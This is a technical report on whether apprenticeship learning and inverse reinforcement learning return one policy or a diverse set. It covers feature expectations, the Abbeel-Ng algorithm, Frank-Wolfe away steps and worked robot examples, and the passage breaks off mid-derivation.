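# Do apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning return one policy or a diverse set?

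## Policies, feature expectations and what counts as diverse

Apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning are two related ways for a machine to learn a task from demonstrations. An expert, usually a person, performs the task several times, and a program learns from the recordings how to perform it. The approach suits tasks that people can do more easily than they can describe. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write those trade-offs down as a formula.

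The algorithm in the 2004 paper learns from one expert and stops with a list of policies. Whether it has learned several ways of acting depends on how good those policies are and on what "several" means. Both points require some formal definitions.

### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a world whose next state depends partly on chance and partly on an agent's actions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

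The value of a policy is the expected sum of γ^t R(s_t) over all time steps t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. When the reward is known, there is usually one optimal policy. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single action is generically best in each state, so the optimal policy is deterministic. Learning from demonstrations starts with an MDP whose reward is not given.

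The rest of this report relies on two summaries of a policy. The first is its occupancy measure. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, for every pair of s and a. It fully describes where the policy spends its time and what it does there.

The other summary, feature expectations, is coarser. A designer describes each state s by a vector φ(s) of k features, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of those features, that is, the expected sum of γ^t φ(s_t). We can compute μ(π) from the occupancy measure by taking a weighted sum of the features, but we can't always recover the occupancy measure from μ(π), since policies that visit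 quite different states may have the same totals.

Feature expectations earn their place through a short derivation in Abbeel and Ng's paper. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), for some weight vector w. Then the value of a policy is the expected sum of γ^t w·φ(s_t). The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and what remains is

value of π = w·μ(π).

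So two policies with equal feature expectations have the same expected return under every reward of this form, and a learner can know this without knowing w.

In a made-up example, a hospital robot starts in the lobby and has to reach the loading bay, where it stays. It chooses only in the lobby, where it can take the north corridor, take the south corridor, cut through a ward or stay where it is. Each corridor uses up two steps, and the ward uses up one. There are two features, "in the bay" and "in the ward", and γ is 0.9.

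| Policy | μ: bay | μ: ward | Value if w = (0.5, −0.5) | Value if w = (0.1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 7.29 | 0 | 3.645 | 0.729 |
| South corridor | 7.29 | 0 | 3.645 | 0.729 |
| Through the ward | 8.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Stay in the lobby | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The north and south routes tie in both columns, and would tie for any other weights, because the features do not distinguish between them, even though a visitor standing in the north corridor would see a great difference.

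Abbeel and Ng show that if a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less. A learner can therefore match the expert closely without finding out the expert's reward. But if the true reward depends on something the features leave out, such as the north corridor running past an operating theatre, the learner can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows with the size of the omission.

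### Two ways to put chance into behaviour

In apprenticeship learning, a mixed policy is a probability distribution over policies. The agent draws one policy at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. A stationary stochastic policy is a single policy that draws a new random action at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Rawat and Rust use "mixed" differently, following game theory in calling any policy with random actions a "mixed strategy".

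If the lottery picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), the weighted average of the two policies' feature expectations. Drawing again at each step does not give this average. If the robot tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to take the north corridor or stay in the lobby for good, its bay total is half of 7.29, or 3.645. If it instead tosses the coin at every step while it is in the lobby, it usually leaves within a step or two, and its bay total is about 6.63.

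A stochastic policy can still reproduce the lottery's averages if it uses the right probabilities. Zahavy and colleagues show how to find them, using an earlier theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire. They average the occupancy measures of the policies in the lottery, and the new policy chooses each action in a state in proportion to its averaged count there. For the robot, the averaged counts in the lobby are 0.5 for going north and 5 for staying, so it should leave with probability 0.5/5.5, or one in eleven, at each step. Its bay total is then exactly 3.645.

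With the lottery, the robot heads straight for the bay in half the runs and never moves in the other half. With the stochastic policy, in every run it waits in the lobby, for ten steps on average, and then leaves. The conversion preserves the feature expectations, and so the value under every w, which means that comparing feature expectations alone would not reveal that the two original behaviours have disappeared.

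### A reward or a policy as the output

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and apprenticeship learning (AL) can start from the same recordings, but IRL produces a reward function and AL produces a policy. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which spares the designer from specifying the reward by hand. The policy AL produces does about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is.

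Zahavy and colleagues describe apprenticeship learning (AL) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as two sides of one game. The learner's lead over the expert is w·μ(π) − w·μ_E, where w is the vector of reward weights, μ(π) is the feature expectations of the learner's policy and μ_E is the expert's. The AL problem is to find the policy, possibly a mixed one, with the largest lead under the worst possible w. The IRL problem is to find the w that makes the best achievable lead as small as possible, which amounts to a reward under which the expert is hard to beat. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the two problems have the same numerical value, but the solution to the first is a policy and the solution to the second is a vector of weights.

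Authors use the terms "apprenticeship learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" loosely. Rawat and Rust list "apprenticeship learning" as a synonym for behavioural cloning, which directly copies the expert's action in each state. Abbeel and Ng call one step of their algorithm an inverse reinforcement learning step, although they state that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward.

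A learned reward is useful because it can apply to situations the demonstrations never covered. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare two robots learning to drive across a city. One copies the expert's turns and has no guidance at a junction the expert never reached, while the other has learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs and can plan a new route. Google Maps has used IRL in roughly this way. According to Rawat and Rust, a model fitted to 110 million trips improved the quality of its route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

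### Many rewards for one behaviour

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They found a great many, a basic difficulty for IRL that they called degeneracy. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal because all policies earn the same reward.

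In terms of feature expectations, a weight vector w explains the expert if w·μ_E is at least as large as w·μ(π) for every other policy π. The zero vector satisfies all of these inequalities. Doubling any solution gives another solution, as does adding two solutions together. Suppose the hospital robot's expert takes the north corridor. Then w explains the expert if the bay's weight is zero or more and the ward's weight is no more than −0.9 times the bay's weight. Both reward columns in the table meet these conditions, although crossing the ward is a minor nuisance under one and bad enough under the other to cancel out the whole benefit of reaching the bay.

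Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, among the candidates, a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This is sensible, but the demonstrations themselves do not force that choice. The problem remains in later work. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers three models of how an expert turns a reward into actions, two of which allow for randomness, and under each of them a "feasible set" of rewards fits the same expert. Extra data can shrink this set. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that demonstrations under two different discount factors can help identify the reward in some settings.

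A large set of rewards need not produce a large set of policies. Doubling a reward, for example, changes no decision. In the robot's case, the two reward columns differ sharply on the ward but still lead the robot to choose the same corridors. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a lemma that makes this precise for agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly. For any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function that assigns a value to each state at each time (zero at the end), exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with those values. Since there are infinitely many such functions, infinitely many rewards make the same policy optimal.

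One reward can also have several optimal policies. For example, all four of the robot's policies are optimal for the all-zero reward. We can therefore infer very little about how many policies a learner will end up with from the number of rewards that fit an expert. A program that picks one reward from the feasible set and then solves for an optimal policy for it ends up with one policy, however large the set was.

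### Three senses of "diverse"

People who call the result of learning diverse may mean any of three things.

A "diverse set" may mean a set of policies that differ from one another. Such a set is easy to produce, but it can include useless policies. For example, "take the north corridor" and "stay in the lobby" are very different, but the second is useless if the task is to get somewhere else. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also allows for this, since it only ensures that at least one policy on the returned list does about as well as the expert.

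They may mean that one policy is random. Rawat and Rust describe how a bonus for random action keeps a learning agent trying every option, so that it does not settle on one too early. But a policy that chooses randomly between actions in each state need not contain two distinct ways of doing the task, as the example of the robot with a one-in-eleven chance of leaving showed. Randomness in the demonstrations also does not prove that the expert had several policies. Economists who fit these models usually assume that the person had one deterministic policy and acted on information the observer lacks. For example, a commuter who takes the bus on wet days looks random to an observer who does not know the weather.

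Or they may mean that the learner returns several policies that differ from one another and are each near-optimal, earning at least some fraction α of the best achievable reward. This requires much more. It needs a measure of difference, and the choice of measure matters because the robot's north and south routes have the same feature expectations but different occupancy measures. It also needs every policy in the set to be good under a reward that apprenticeship learning leaves unspecified. For example, an expert who always takes the north corridor is consistent with reward weights of (0.5, −0.5) and of (0.1, −0.9). With α at 0.95, the trip through the ward is near-optimal under the first weights, at almost 99% of the best value, but earns nothing under the second.

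This last sense is the most demanding, and it is the right test for any method that claims to return more than one behaviour. A robot that has learned two good routes can take the second when the first is closed, whereas learning to loiter in the lobby gives it no other way to reach its destination.

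## 2004: an algorithm that returns a list of policies

Abbeel and Ng wanted one policy whose feature expectations lie close to the expert's. Their algorithm finds a new policy in every round and returns all of them when it stops.

### The search, round by round

The main version, called the max-margin method, takes an MDP without a reward function, a list of features, the expert's feature expectations μ_E and a tolerance ε. It runs as follows.

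1. Pick any policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, on which the expert most outperforms every policy found so far. Call the size of that lead t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop and return every policy found.
4. Otherwise, treat R(s) = w·φ(s) as the reward and solve for its optimal policy.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

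In step 2, the expert's lead under a given w is its lead over the best of the earlier policies. With μ_j for the feature expectations of the j-th policy on the list, the step computes

t = max over w of min over j of w·(μ_E − μ_j).

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic term and linear constraints. A support vector machine solves the same problem to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here, one group contains only the expert's point and the other contains the points for all the earlier policies.

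Abbeel and Ng describe step 2 as guessing the reward the expert is optimising. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano prefers to call w a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. Step 4 then looks for a policy that w classifies as the expert. He explains that step 2 has to compare the expert with all the earlier policies because the two steps could cycle forever if it used only the latest one.

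Suppose the hospital robot's expert cuts through the ward on half of her trips and uses the north corridor on the rest, and the search starts from the policy of staying in the lobby. The reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of this policy depends almost entirely on reaching the bay, and the best policy for it is the quickest route, through the ward. The next reward must put her ahead of both policies, so it penalises the ward heavily. (It is the (0.1, −0.9) from the earlier table, scaled to length 1.) Both corridors are optimal for this reward, and the solver returns one of them, say the south. The expert's totals are now the average of the totals for two policies on the list, so no reward puts her ahead of all three. The search stops and returns "stay in the lobby", "through the ward" and "south corridor".

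### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program during the search. It keeps a running point, μ̄, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. After each new policy, with feature expectations μ_new, the program draws the line from μ̄ to μ_new and moves μ̄ to the point on that line closest to the expert:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + [(μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_new − μ̄)] (μ_new − μ̄).

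The next reward weights are μ_E − μ̄, the vector from the running point to the expert's feature expectations, and t is its length. The rest of the loop stays the same.

The fraction in square brackets is how far along the line to move. With an exact μ_E it lies between 0 and 1, so μ̄ stays a weighted average of policies the program has found. Zahavy and colleagues point out that when μ_E is estimated from recordings, the fraction can fall outside that range, and the program then has to bring it back within the range. They identify this method with a known optimisation procedure called Frank-Wolfe.

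### What the list guarantees

The guarantee follows from the stopping rule. Step 2 finds the reward that gives the expert her largest lead over the best policy on the list, and the algorithm stops when that lead is at most ε. So for every weight vector w of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list earns at least the expert's value minus ε.

Which policy is good may depend on w. In the robot's case, the south corridor does at least as well as the expert if crossing the ward does more harm than the earlier arrival is worth, and the route through the ward does at least as well as the expert if crossing does less harm than that. The expert's behaviour doesn't show which is true, because she used both kinds of route equally often.

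Later policies in the search aren't always better, and the 2004 guarantee doesn't single out the last one. The robot's last policy is the south corridor. If crossing the ward is harmless, with w = (1, 0), this policy earns 7.29, less than the expert's 7.695 and the 8.1 earned by the ward route, which was found a round earlier. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) appears to assume that the last policy is the one to keep, since it summarises the algorithm as stopping with a single policy, the last one computed.

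### Two ways to get one policy

A robot can't act on a list, and Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish the job.

One way to choose a policy is for the designer to test or examine the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. This makes sense for tasks like driving, where someone who can't write down the reward may still recognise good driving. The designer's judgement supplies what the demonstrations left out, but the designer has to look through the list.

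The other way needs no human help. It uses a second quadratic program to find nonnegative weights λ_i, summing to 1, that bring the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations as close as possible to μ_E. Because the search stopped with a margin of at most ε, this average lies within ε of μ_E. The weights are the probabilities of choosing each policy in a mixed policy. The robot would therefore toss a fair coin to choose between the ward and the south corridor, and would never stay in the lobby.

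The mixed policy's value is therefore within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class, so it can't do much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Christiano similarly complains on Arbital that the method can never outperform the expert and will copy every quirk that the features can measure. Both objections are right about the mixture but not about a policy that a person picks from the list, because the list's guarantee has only a lower limit. With w = (1, 0), a designer who chose the ward route would beat the expert.

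Abbeel and Ng shorten the list of policies the designer has to inspect. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point in k-dimensional space that is a weighted average of many points is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. The point closest to the expert is such an average, so k + 1 policies are enough to produce it. For any reward, the average value of those policies, using their mixture weights, is within ε of the expert's, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. The designer therefore has to examine at most k + 1 policies, or 16 for a problem with 15 features.

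This shortening keeps policies whose average matches the expert. It can keep a policy because its faults cancel out another's, and remove an excellent policy that isn't necessary for the average to match.

### How long the search takes

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor while that distance is above ε. The starting distance is at most √k/(1 − γ), so a limited number of rounds brings it down to ε.

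A second theorem deals with the fact that a learner has only recordings of the expert, from which it has to estimate μ_E. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a bigger world does not by itself call for more rounds or more demonstrations.

Both numbers are very conservative. With 15 features and ε set to a tenth of the largest total that any feature can reach, the formula in the proof gives about 11,000 rounds, and the second theorem gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. Abbeel and Ng's own driving experiment also had 15 features, but it used 30 rounds and one demonstration. The theorems show that the search ends, but they are a poor guide to how many policies the list will contain.

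The bound on rounds also assumes that step 4 finds an optimal policy. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) adapts the bound to a solver that is accurate to within an error ε_RL. The ε² in the bound becomes ε² − ε_RL, so the bound grows without limit as ε_RL approaches ε². A less accurate solver can therefore produce a longer list of policies for the same expert and task.

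### The gridworld experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent tried to move in one of four directions, but 30% of the time it made a random move instead. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, with one feature per region indicating whether the agent was in it. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a positive reward. The expert followed the optimal policy for these rewards, which were hidden from the learner.

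When μ_E was known exactly, the two versions of the algorithm approached the expert at similar speeds over 30 rounds. The projection method did slightly better on average over 40 runs.

They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three simpler learners. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two worked region by region. One chose each action as often as the expert had in that region, and the other always took the expert's most common action there. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. The first learner needed far more, and the two region-by-region learners never came that close, because one rule for a whole region is too crude to express the expert's policy.

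The algorithm's score was the value of the best policy in the returned set. The experimenters used the true reward to find that policy, which a real user couldn't do. The best policy in a set always does at least as well as any mixture of the set, so this score is an upper limit on the value of the mixture chosen by the quadratic program. A person choosing a policy by eye could do worse than either. The result is good evidence that the set contains a strong policy, but it doesn't measure the quality of the others.

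### Five driving styles

For the second experiment, Abbeel and Ng built a simulated highway on which the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, but it can't slow down, so leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features record the car's position across the road, and the other ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, with zero meaning a collision.

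One author drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. "Nice" avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. "Nasty" hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drives off the road on the right and comes back to hit cars. "Middle lane" stays in the middle and ignores other cars. For each style, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose one policy by inspection.

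The table compares the share of time that the expert and the chosen policy spent in each situation, with the expert's figure first.

| Style | Colliding | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% / 0% | 20% / 23% | 60% / 60% | 7% / 8% |
| Nasty | 12% / 13% | 47% / 32% | 47% / 58% | 0% / 0% |
| Right lane nice | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | 29% / 26% |
| Right lane nasty | 6% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 27% | 71% / 73% |
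| Middle lane | 6% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Most of the pairs are close, and the paper reports that the algorithm reproduced the character of every style. That judgement came from watching the policies, because there was no true reward to score them against.

The nasty style has the biggest mismatch between the expert and the chosen policy. The expert spent 47% of its time in the middle lane and 47% in the right lane, while the chosen policy spent 32% in the middle and 58% on the right. Only the mixture of policies is guaranteed to match the expert's totals, so a single policy picked from the list may differ. The mismatch may not matter if the aim is to hit cars, because the chosen policy spent slightly more of its time colliding than the expert did. It seems to be nasty in a somewhat different way, although finding a different way was not a goal.

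The variety in these five styles came from five demonstrations, each used in a separate run, so it does not prove that the algorithm returns a varied set of behaviours. The driver demonstrated a careful ("nice") style and a destructive ("nasty") one, and the algorithm learned a matching policy for each. The reward behind the chosen nice policy gives collisions a weight of −0.08, and the one behind the nasty policy gives them +0.23. Each run produced a list of around 30 policies, or about 150 altogether. Abbeel and Ng report figures for the five they chose and do not describe the others.

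### A by-product of the search

Abbeel and Ng never claimed that the list was diverse. They state the problem as finding "a policy" that performs close to the expert, and their abstract refers to "the policy output by the algorithm". They measured the distance to the expert, the value of the best policy in the set and the behaviour of the policies they picked by hand, but not how much the policies on one list differ or how many of them are good.

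The max-margin method does force the policies on the list to differ somewhat. Each new policy is optimal for the latest weight vector w, so under w it does at least as well as the expert, who beats every earlier policy by at least t. Because w has length 1, the new policy's feature expectations must be at least t away from those of every earlier policy. The search continues only while t is above ε, so, with an exact solver and an exact μ_E, the feature expectations of any two policies on the list are more than ε apart.

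This is a weak kind of diversity. The distance doesn't measure quality, and each policy is guaranteed to be optimal only for one guess at the reward, which the program may have dropped a round later. The starting policy doesn't have even that guarantee, because the program picked it at random. The rule also excludes the kind of alternative a user might want most. Once the robot's list includes the south corridor, it can never include the north corridor, because the two have identical feature expectations. The projection method doesn't guarantee the minimum distance, because it compares the expert with a running average rather than with each earlier policy, so it can find the same policy twice.

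Later researchers have treated a long list as a disadvantage. Syed and Schapire designed an algorithm whose number of rounds grows with log k, whereas the 2004 bound grows with k log k. Their mixture therefore contains fewer policies, which they count as an advantage.

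## The geometry of the mixed policy that matches the expert

The 2004 mixed policy is a random choice among policies, weighted so that their average feature expectations match the expert's. The policies included and their probabilities depend largely on where the expert's feature expectations lie among those of all the policies the learner could follow.

### The feature-expectation polytope

With k features, a policy's feature expectations are a point in k-dimensional space. Zahavy and colleagues form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. They call this hull the feature-expectation polytope. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, such as a polygon, in any number of dimensions. A mixed policy's point is a weighted average of the points of the policies it mixes, so it lies in the polytope, and every point in the polytope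 belongs to at least one mixed policy.

For the hospital robot, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the lobby at (0, 0), the ward route at (8.1, 0.9) and the corridors at (7.29, 0). The robot has four policies, but the triangle has only three corners because the two corridors share one.

Any linear reward is highest on some part of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2019), in *Active set complexity of the Away-step Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, call this part the face that the reward exposes. For most rewards it is a single corner. But with w = (1, −0.9), the ward route and the corridors are both worth 7.29, so the face is the whole edge between them. The all-zero reward exposes the entire polytope.

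An expert who always takes the north corridor is at a corner of the triangle, and her behavior is optimal for a wide range of rewards. If she alternates between the ward and the corridor, she is partway along an edge, and her behavior is optimal only for (1, −0.9), its positive multiples and zero. If she is inside the triangle, her behavior is optimal only for the zero reward. Zahavy and colleagues note that an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary.

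Apprenticeship learning maximizes the learner's lead over the expert under the worst reward weights of length at most 1. For a learner at point x, the worst weights point from x towards the expert, and the learner trails by the distance between the two points. The best mixed policy is therefore the one closest to the expert, which is found by projecting the expert's point, μ_E, onto the polytope. If μ_E is exact, it lies in the polytope and the distance is zero. If μ_E is estimated from a few recordings, it may lie outside, and the projection is then the nearest point on the boundary.

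Drawing the polytope is possible only in toy problems, because |A| actions and |S| states give |A|^|S| deterministic policies. A grid of 25 cells with four actions has more than 10^15 such policies.

### One corner in each round

The Frank-Wolfe method can minimise a convex function over a convex set, such as the polytope, without constructing the whole set. It only needs a way to find the best corner for a linear objective. In each round, it computes the gradient at the current point, finds the corner furthest in the downhill direction and moves part of the way towards it.

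For apprenticeship learning, Zahavy and colleagues use half the squared distance to the expert:

h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖².

From x, the distance to μ_E falls fastest in the direction μ_E − x. The program finds the corner furthest in that direction by maximising (μ_E − x)·μ(π) over all policies, which is the same as solving the MDP with reward weights w = μ_E − x. An ordinary planning algorithm can do this without listing every policy. The program then moves to the point closest to μ_E on the line segment between x and the new corner.

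These are exactly the steps of Abbeel and Ng's projection method, with their running point μ̄ as x. Zahavy and colleagues find the name ironic because the method's advantage is that it never has to project onto the polytope. They add one line to the 2004 procedure that updates the lottery's probabilities at each step, so these don't have to be computed at the end.

Each new policy joins the list because it corrects a shortfall in the current mixture. The reward μ_E − μ̄ gives positive weight to features the mixture has too little of and negative weight to those it has too much of. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes the projection method as a game in which the reward is always the best reply to the mixture so far, meaning the reward under which the mixture's shortfall is largest. The new policy corrects that shortfall as strongly as any policy can, but it may be extreme and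 need not be good at the expert's task as a whole.

### A guard with three posts

A made-up guard robot shows what this does to the mixture. At the start of each night it chooses a post and stays there until morning. One feature is the share of the night for which it has the front door in view, and the other is the same for the back door. It has three policies:

- A, the front door, at (1, 0)
- B, the back door, at (0, 1)
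- C, the charging dock, which has no view of either door, at (0, 0).

The expert chooses the front door on half her nights and the back door on the other half, so her point is (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the edge from A to B.

Suppose the search starts from C. The first reward is (0.5, 0.5), for which A and B tie, and the solver happens to return A. The closest point to the expert on the line from C to A is (0.5, 0). That mixture watches the front door often enough but never the back door, so the next reward is (0, 0.5) and the next policy is B. The program continues like this:

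| Round | Policy added | Mixture point | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 1 | A | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.224 |
| 3 | A | (0.408, 0.338) | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.254 | 0.186 |
| 10 | B | (0.414, 0.437) | 0.414 | 0.437 | 0.150 | 0.107 |

After three rounds the robot would still spend a quarter of its nights in the dock, which the expert never does. The dock is in the mix only because the search started from it. Each later round multiplies the dock's weight by a number slightly below 1, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero, and after 100 rounds it is still about 0.05.

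The same search takes one step when it starts from A. The first reward is (−0.5, 0.5), and the best policy for it is B. The line from A to B passes through the expert's point, so the program stops with half A and half B and never finds the dock.

Given A, B and C from the longer search, Abbeel and Ng's final quadratic program would compute the best weights from scratch and also return half A and half B. No other weights on these three policies reach the expert's point, so here the starting policy affects the list of policies found but not the final mixed policy.

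The example also shows that the length of the list is a poor measure of its variety. Starting from C, the program alternates between adding A and B, so 100 rounds produce 101 entries but only three different policies.

### Convergence and the number of policies

According to Bomze and colleagues, the plain Frank-Wolfe method typically zigzags, as it does here between A and B, whenever it approaches a solution on the boundary, and it cannot identify the smallest face containing the solution in a finite number of rounds. An optimal expert is hard for the method to match because she is on the boundary.

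The known theory of Frank-Wolfe gives Zahavy and colleagues a bound on the distance after t rounds. When μ_E is exact, the bound is

½‖μ̄ − μ_E‖² ≤ 2k / ((1 − γ)²(t + 1)).

Halving the distance can therefore take four times as many rounds. To come within ε of the expert, the program needs on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, which is Abbeel and Ng's bound without its logarithm. For 15 features and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible feature total, that is about 6,000 rounds instead of 11,000.

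Each round can add one policy to the lottery. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that after T rounds the current point is an average of at most T + 1 corners. In *Revisiting the Approximate Carathéodory Problem via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, Combettes and Pokutta (2019) restate a theorem that an average of on the order of D²/ε² corners can come within ε of any point in a convex set of diameter D, measured as ordinary distance. A looser match therefore needs fewer policies. They derive smaller numbers for some points, such as those in the interior or those that are averages of corners close together, so the number of policies needed also depends partly on the expert's position in the set.

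For an exact match, Carathéodory's theorem limits how many policies are needed, and Abbeel and Ng used it to cut the list to k + 1. In the plane, the theorem means that any point in a polygon lies inside or on the edge of a triangle whose corners are also corners of the polygon.

The proof gives a procedure for shortening the list. If the lottery contains more than k + 1 policies, there are numbers c_i, not all zero, such that the c_i sum to zero and the vectors c_i μ(π_i) also sum to zero. Changing every weight from λ_i to λ_i − s c_i, for some number s, leaves the total probability and the average unchanged. The procedure increases s from zero until one of the weights reaches zero, removes that policy, and repeats until at most k + 1 policies remain.

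Frank-Wolfe programs do not do this automatically. Wirth, Besançon and Pokutta (2024), in *The Pivoting Framework*, note that the usual limit on the number of corners in the average is the number of rounds or the total number of corners, whichever is smaller. Their add-on performs one extra algebraic step whenever a new corner is added and keeps the number at or below the dimension of the set plus one, without worsening the main convergence guarantees. If all the remaining corners lie on one face, the limit falls to the dimension of that face plus one, which is two for an edge. In a test on recovering a sparse signal, the add-on halved the number of corners in use and converged at the same speed.

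### Away steps

Zahavy and colleagues propose a different fix for the lingering dock. Their version of the search keeps the list of policies with their current weights and considers two moves in each round. One is the ordinary Frank-Wolfe step towards the best new corner. The other, an "away step", moves the mixture directly away from the policy on the list that scores worst under the current reward μ_E − μ̄, which lowers that policy's weight and raises the others in proportion. The program takes whichever move reduces the distance more steeply, and chooses its length by the same search along a line. If the away step is as long as it can be, the policy's weight reaches zero and the program drops the policy from the list.

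After two rounds, the guard robot's mixture is at (0.3, 0.4), with 0.3 of the weight on the dock. The two moves are equally steep, and the published procedure breaks ties in favour of the away step. Moving away from C takes the mixture to (0.42, 0.56) and cuts the dock's weight to 0.02 in one round, whereas the plain method leaves it at 0.25. Two rounds after the away step, the dock's weight is about one ten-millionth.

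This changes the rate of convergence. With away steps, h falls at least as fast as exp(−ρt), where

ρ = (1 − γ)²C² / (8k).

The number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². Zahavy and colleagues describe this as the first proof of such a rate for apprenticeship learning. C is the facial distance, the smallest gap between any face of the polytope and the convex hull of the corners not on that face.

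The guarantee is weak, though, for a thin polytope, which has a small facial distance. With each triangle's actual diameter in place of the general limit √k/(1 − γ), the formula guarantees that h halves about every 22 rounds for the guard robot. For the hospital robot, whose triangle is long and narrow, it guarantees a halving only about every 570 rounds, even though both problems have two features. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound the facial distance from an MDP's description, so a designer usually can't know in advance how good the guarantee is.

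They compared the two methods on two simulated tasks, averaging ten runs of each:

| Setting | Gridworld | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5 × 5 cells, one with a positive reward | Three-lane highway, one other car visible |
| Rounds of search | 100 | 50 |
| Simulated runs to estimate each policy's feature expectations | 300 | 1,000 |
| Length of each run, in steps | 50 | 40 |
| Q-learning steps to find each new policy | 300 | 1,000 |

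Q-learning is a standard trial-and-error method for finding a good policy. The away-step version came closer to the expert in both tasks, and the researchers call its advantage clear. They report that the advantage grew when they gave both methods more computation, which brought the experiment nearer to the exact calculations that the theory assumes.

The experiment measured how far the mixture was from the expert. It supports the claim about speed, but the researchers did not report how many policies remained, how good each one was or how much they differed from each other.

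Away steps remove weight from what Zahavy and colleagues call "bad policies", where "bad" only means unhelpful for matching the expert's average. Suppose the guard robot had a post in the hall with both doors in view, and the expert split her nights between the front door and the dock. An away step would remove weight from the hall because it has too much of the back-door feature, even though the hall is the best post available under any reward that values seeing both doors.

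Away steps also don't always remove a policy completely. Bomze and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, away steps discard every corner outside the face exposed by the downhill direction at the solution, and do so in a finite number of rounds. When the mixture matches the expert exactly, that direction is zero, so the face is the whole polytope and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any corner is discarded. The guard robot's dock can therefore keep a tiny weight. If the estimate of μ_E lies outside the polytope, the direction is not zero and the theorem can guarantee that some corners are discarded, but which face remains depends on the error in the estimate.

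### When every policy in the lottery is good

Whether the lottery contains several good policies depends on whether the expert is optimal. Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't require that, but suppose that she is, for some true weights w*. Let the mixture give weight λ_i to policy π_i, and write μ_i for that policy's feature expectations. Since the λ_i sum to 1,

w*·μ_E − w*·μ̄ = Σ λ_i (w*·μ_E − w*·μ_i).

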